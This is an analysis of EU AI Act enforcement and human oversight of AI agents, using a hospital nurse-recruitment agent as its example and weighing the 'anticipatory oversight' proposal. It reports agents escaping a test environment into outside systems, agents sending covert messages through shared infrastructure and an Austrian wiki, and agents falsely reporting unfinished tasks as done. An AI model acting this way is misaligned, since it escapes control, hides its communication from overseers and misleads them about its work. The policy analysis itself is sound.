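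Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A provider that has not signed must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

None of these rules requires a person to be in control of the model at any moment. The EESC wanted people to keep control "at all times", whereas under the code the provider estimates how likely people are to lose control and decides whether that risk is acceptable. The code's approach is more realistic, but two providers with the same test results could decide differently about whether to release a model. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Some flexibility is useful because a list of dangerous abilities written in 2024 would already be out of date, but it also makes violations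 harder to prove.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It acts through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers:

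| Article | What the Commission can do | Possible use after an agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Find out what the provider knew, and when |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Test whether the model would do the same again |
| 93 | Order a provider to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require better safeguards before the model stays on the market |
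| 101 | Impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater | Penalise a late report or a misleading answer |

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission usually holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 providers received a request. Most had not yet been in informal contact with the office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

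Staffing may be the tighter limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July, little more than one for each provider that received a request. The office also relies on complaints and whistleblowers to learn about problems, and has opened channels for both. Brando Benifei, who steers work on the AI Act in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one incident involving an AI agent from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

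### An agent in a high-risk job

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to recruit nurses. The agent reads applications, checks certificates, writes to applicants and arranges interviews. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so Article 14 will apply from December 2027. The hospital's human resources officer must then be able to monitor the agent, override it and stop it.

If 600 people apply and the agent takes 40 actions for each, the officer has 24,000 actions to check. At 30 seconds each, that takes 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, so the hospital would gain little from using the agent. Checking every action could also make the results worse. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and the officer catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, she adds more errors than she removes if she also stops more than about 1 in 1,100 of the right ones. And if the agent doesn't wait for her approval, it may have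 sent 50 emails before she has read the first.

She could instead look only at the overall results, but by then any harm may already have happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. The agent has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. Similarly, the hospital's agent might stop pursuing certificates that take a long time to verify, most of which belong to nurses who trained abroad.

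### Setting limits beforehand

Baum and colleagues propose that people do more of the overseeing before the agent starts. In "anticipatory oversight", the person responsible writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four parts:

| Part of the agenda | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Fill 12 nursing posts, with patient safety more important than speed |
| Limits of authority | The agent may request documents and arrange interviews, but may not reject anyone |
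| Considerations | Nurses who trained abroad should get a fair chance even if their certificates take longer to check |
| Triggers for handing over to a person | A certificate looks forged, or applicants from one group fall well behind the rest |

The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards the officer reviews its work across many applications, corrects the agenda and lets it continue. She still intervenes while it works, but mainly at points she chose in advance.

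The agenda needs a means of enforcement. Training can make the model more likely to follow instructions, the agent's design can block certain actions, and outside barriers can cut off the agent's access to other systems. Technical barriers matter most when the agent misreads its instructions. If a hospital's email system blocks rejection letters from the agent, the agent cannot send one even if it misreads its instructions.

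Part of this idea was already in the Commission's White Paper, which treated design limits as a form of oversight. In the White Paper, however, the manufacturer sets the limit once, while under the proposal the hospital writes an agenda for its own work and keeps revising it. The proposal also includes the decision not to use an agent at all, as human-in-command originally did.

The proposal fits Article 14 fairly well. Baum and colleagues require that people can compare the agent's actions with the agenda, which corresponds to the overseer's ability to understand and monitor a system. The agenda has to state reasons as well as rules, which helps the overseer interpret what the agent did. The overseer must also be able to change the agenda quickly. Together with the outside barriers, this supports the overseer's power to override or stop the system.

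That covers four of the five abilities in Article 14. Baum and colleagues match none of their requirements to the fifth, awareness of automation bias, although an officer who reads an agent's tidy summary of 24,000 actions may well trust it too much. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The hospital would do better to compare its own email records with the agent's report.

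The hospital would probably have to write the agenda, because deployers assign the overseers. Baum and colleagues leave open whether a detailed agenda could count as a "substantial modification" of the agent, which would make the hospital a provider with far heavier duties. If so, hospitals would have a reason to write vague agendas.

An agenda can also become paperwork that makes control look better than it is. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements make empty oversight easier to recognise but do not prevent it. They have not tested the proposal, and they leave open how many actions a person can inspect before losing concentration. In their view, current agents do not seem to meet the requirements, so organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. Article 14 is less strict, or at least less clear, because the oversight it requires depends on the risk, the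 agent's autonomy and the setting.

### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

Suppose the hospital forbids the agent from contacting an applicant's current employer. The agent contacts a clinic where a nurse used to work to confirm her dates of employment. The clinic has since merged with her current employer, which learns that she wants to leave and cancels her promotion. The agent followed its instructions, and nobody at the hospital knew about the merger.

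Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the agenda still owes the nurse an explanation, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability". The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid in the situation itself, and nobody had one here. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The officer could not have foreseen this email, but she could take precautions against breaches of confidentiality in general, and it was her job to do so.

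The reply is convincing because it requires so little. The officer has to explain what the agenda contained and why, and if the agenda was reasonable, nobody should blame her. If the agent had ignored a clear instruction, she and its provider would each owe a full explanation, so neither could refuse to give one by pointing to the other.

However, an explanation does not restore the nurse's promotion, and Baum and colleagues do not settle who should compensate her. She would have to rely on data protection law and national rules on fault. They also exclude cases in which an institution, not an individual, is in charge, or in which several agents work together. Most deployers under the AI Act are organisations, so the theory needs more work before it covers an ordinary hospital.

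### When agents left their test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) describes how around 1,200 agents had earlier exchanged tens of thousands of messages through shared infrastructure that nobody had set up for that purpose.

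This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people keep control at all times. The developers had chosen the test and set its limits, but a stop button only helps once somebody notices a problem. The incident also points to a risk in anticipatory oversight, which relies on barriers such as closed test environments. People have to test these barriers and watch for breaches. However, the agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent that arranges job interviews would do anything similar.

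Fortunato criticises the AI Act for assessing single models, much as regulators before the financial crisis examined single banks and missed the danger in the system as a whole. He also argues that each decision to hand a task to an agent may be sensible, but that together these decisions leave people with formal authority and little effective control. His first point is largely right about the Act's duties, which fall on the provider of each model, although Recital 110 does mention the effects of interaction and chain reactions.

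It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had entered outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases raised this question. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that the exemption applies because it never meant to test the model in the real world. However, under Recital 115, providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. It would also be odd if a company could avoid the rules because its safeguards had failed.

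Reporting was also a problem when OpenAI's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The company confirmed this publicly on 5 September. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a press report that Cornelißen cites. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, so it is hard to say whether a delay of several weeks would break the rule.

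### What the institutions have said since August 2026

European officials now talk openly about losing control of AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, warned of it in August and wanted AI to operate within security constraints, according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). On 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their advanced models under control", which implies that the Commission did not think they already were.

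The Commission nevertheless considers its powers sufficient. Regnier pointed out that it can recall a model in extreme cases, and Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU relies on the threat of large fines and bans. A recall removes a model from the European market, but a company could still run the same model in a laboratory in California, from which agents could reach European computers over the internet.

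Commission President Ursula von der Leyen went further on 16 September and called for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In 2017 the EESC asked "if, when and how" to use AI, and her call extends that question to AI development. The EU cannot set the pace for American or Chinese developers by itself, and its own governments want to catch up with them. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that leaders met on 13 November and discussed both how to strengthen Europe's AI industry and how to deal with the risks.

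The day before, the European Parliament had adopted a resolution on AI in the EU's own institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Members wanted humans to oversee this use of AI and no political decisions to be purely automated, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). They also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security.

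The most useful statement for agents came on 16 November from the Commission's chief scientific advisors and its European Group on Ethics. They argue in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They would let lower-risk uses proceed faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a system is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

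Whether an action can be reversed is a practical test of when an agent should stop and wait for a person. The recruitment agent can move an interview without asking, because the hospital can move it back. It should ask before emailing a former employer, because the hospital can't take back what the email reveals.
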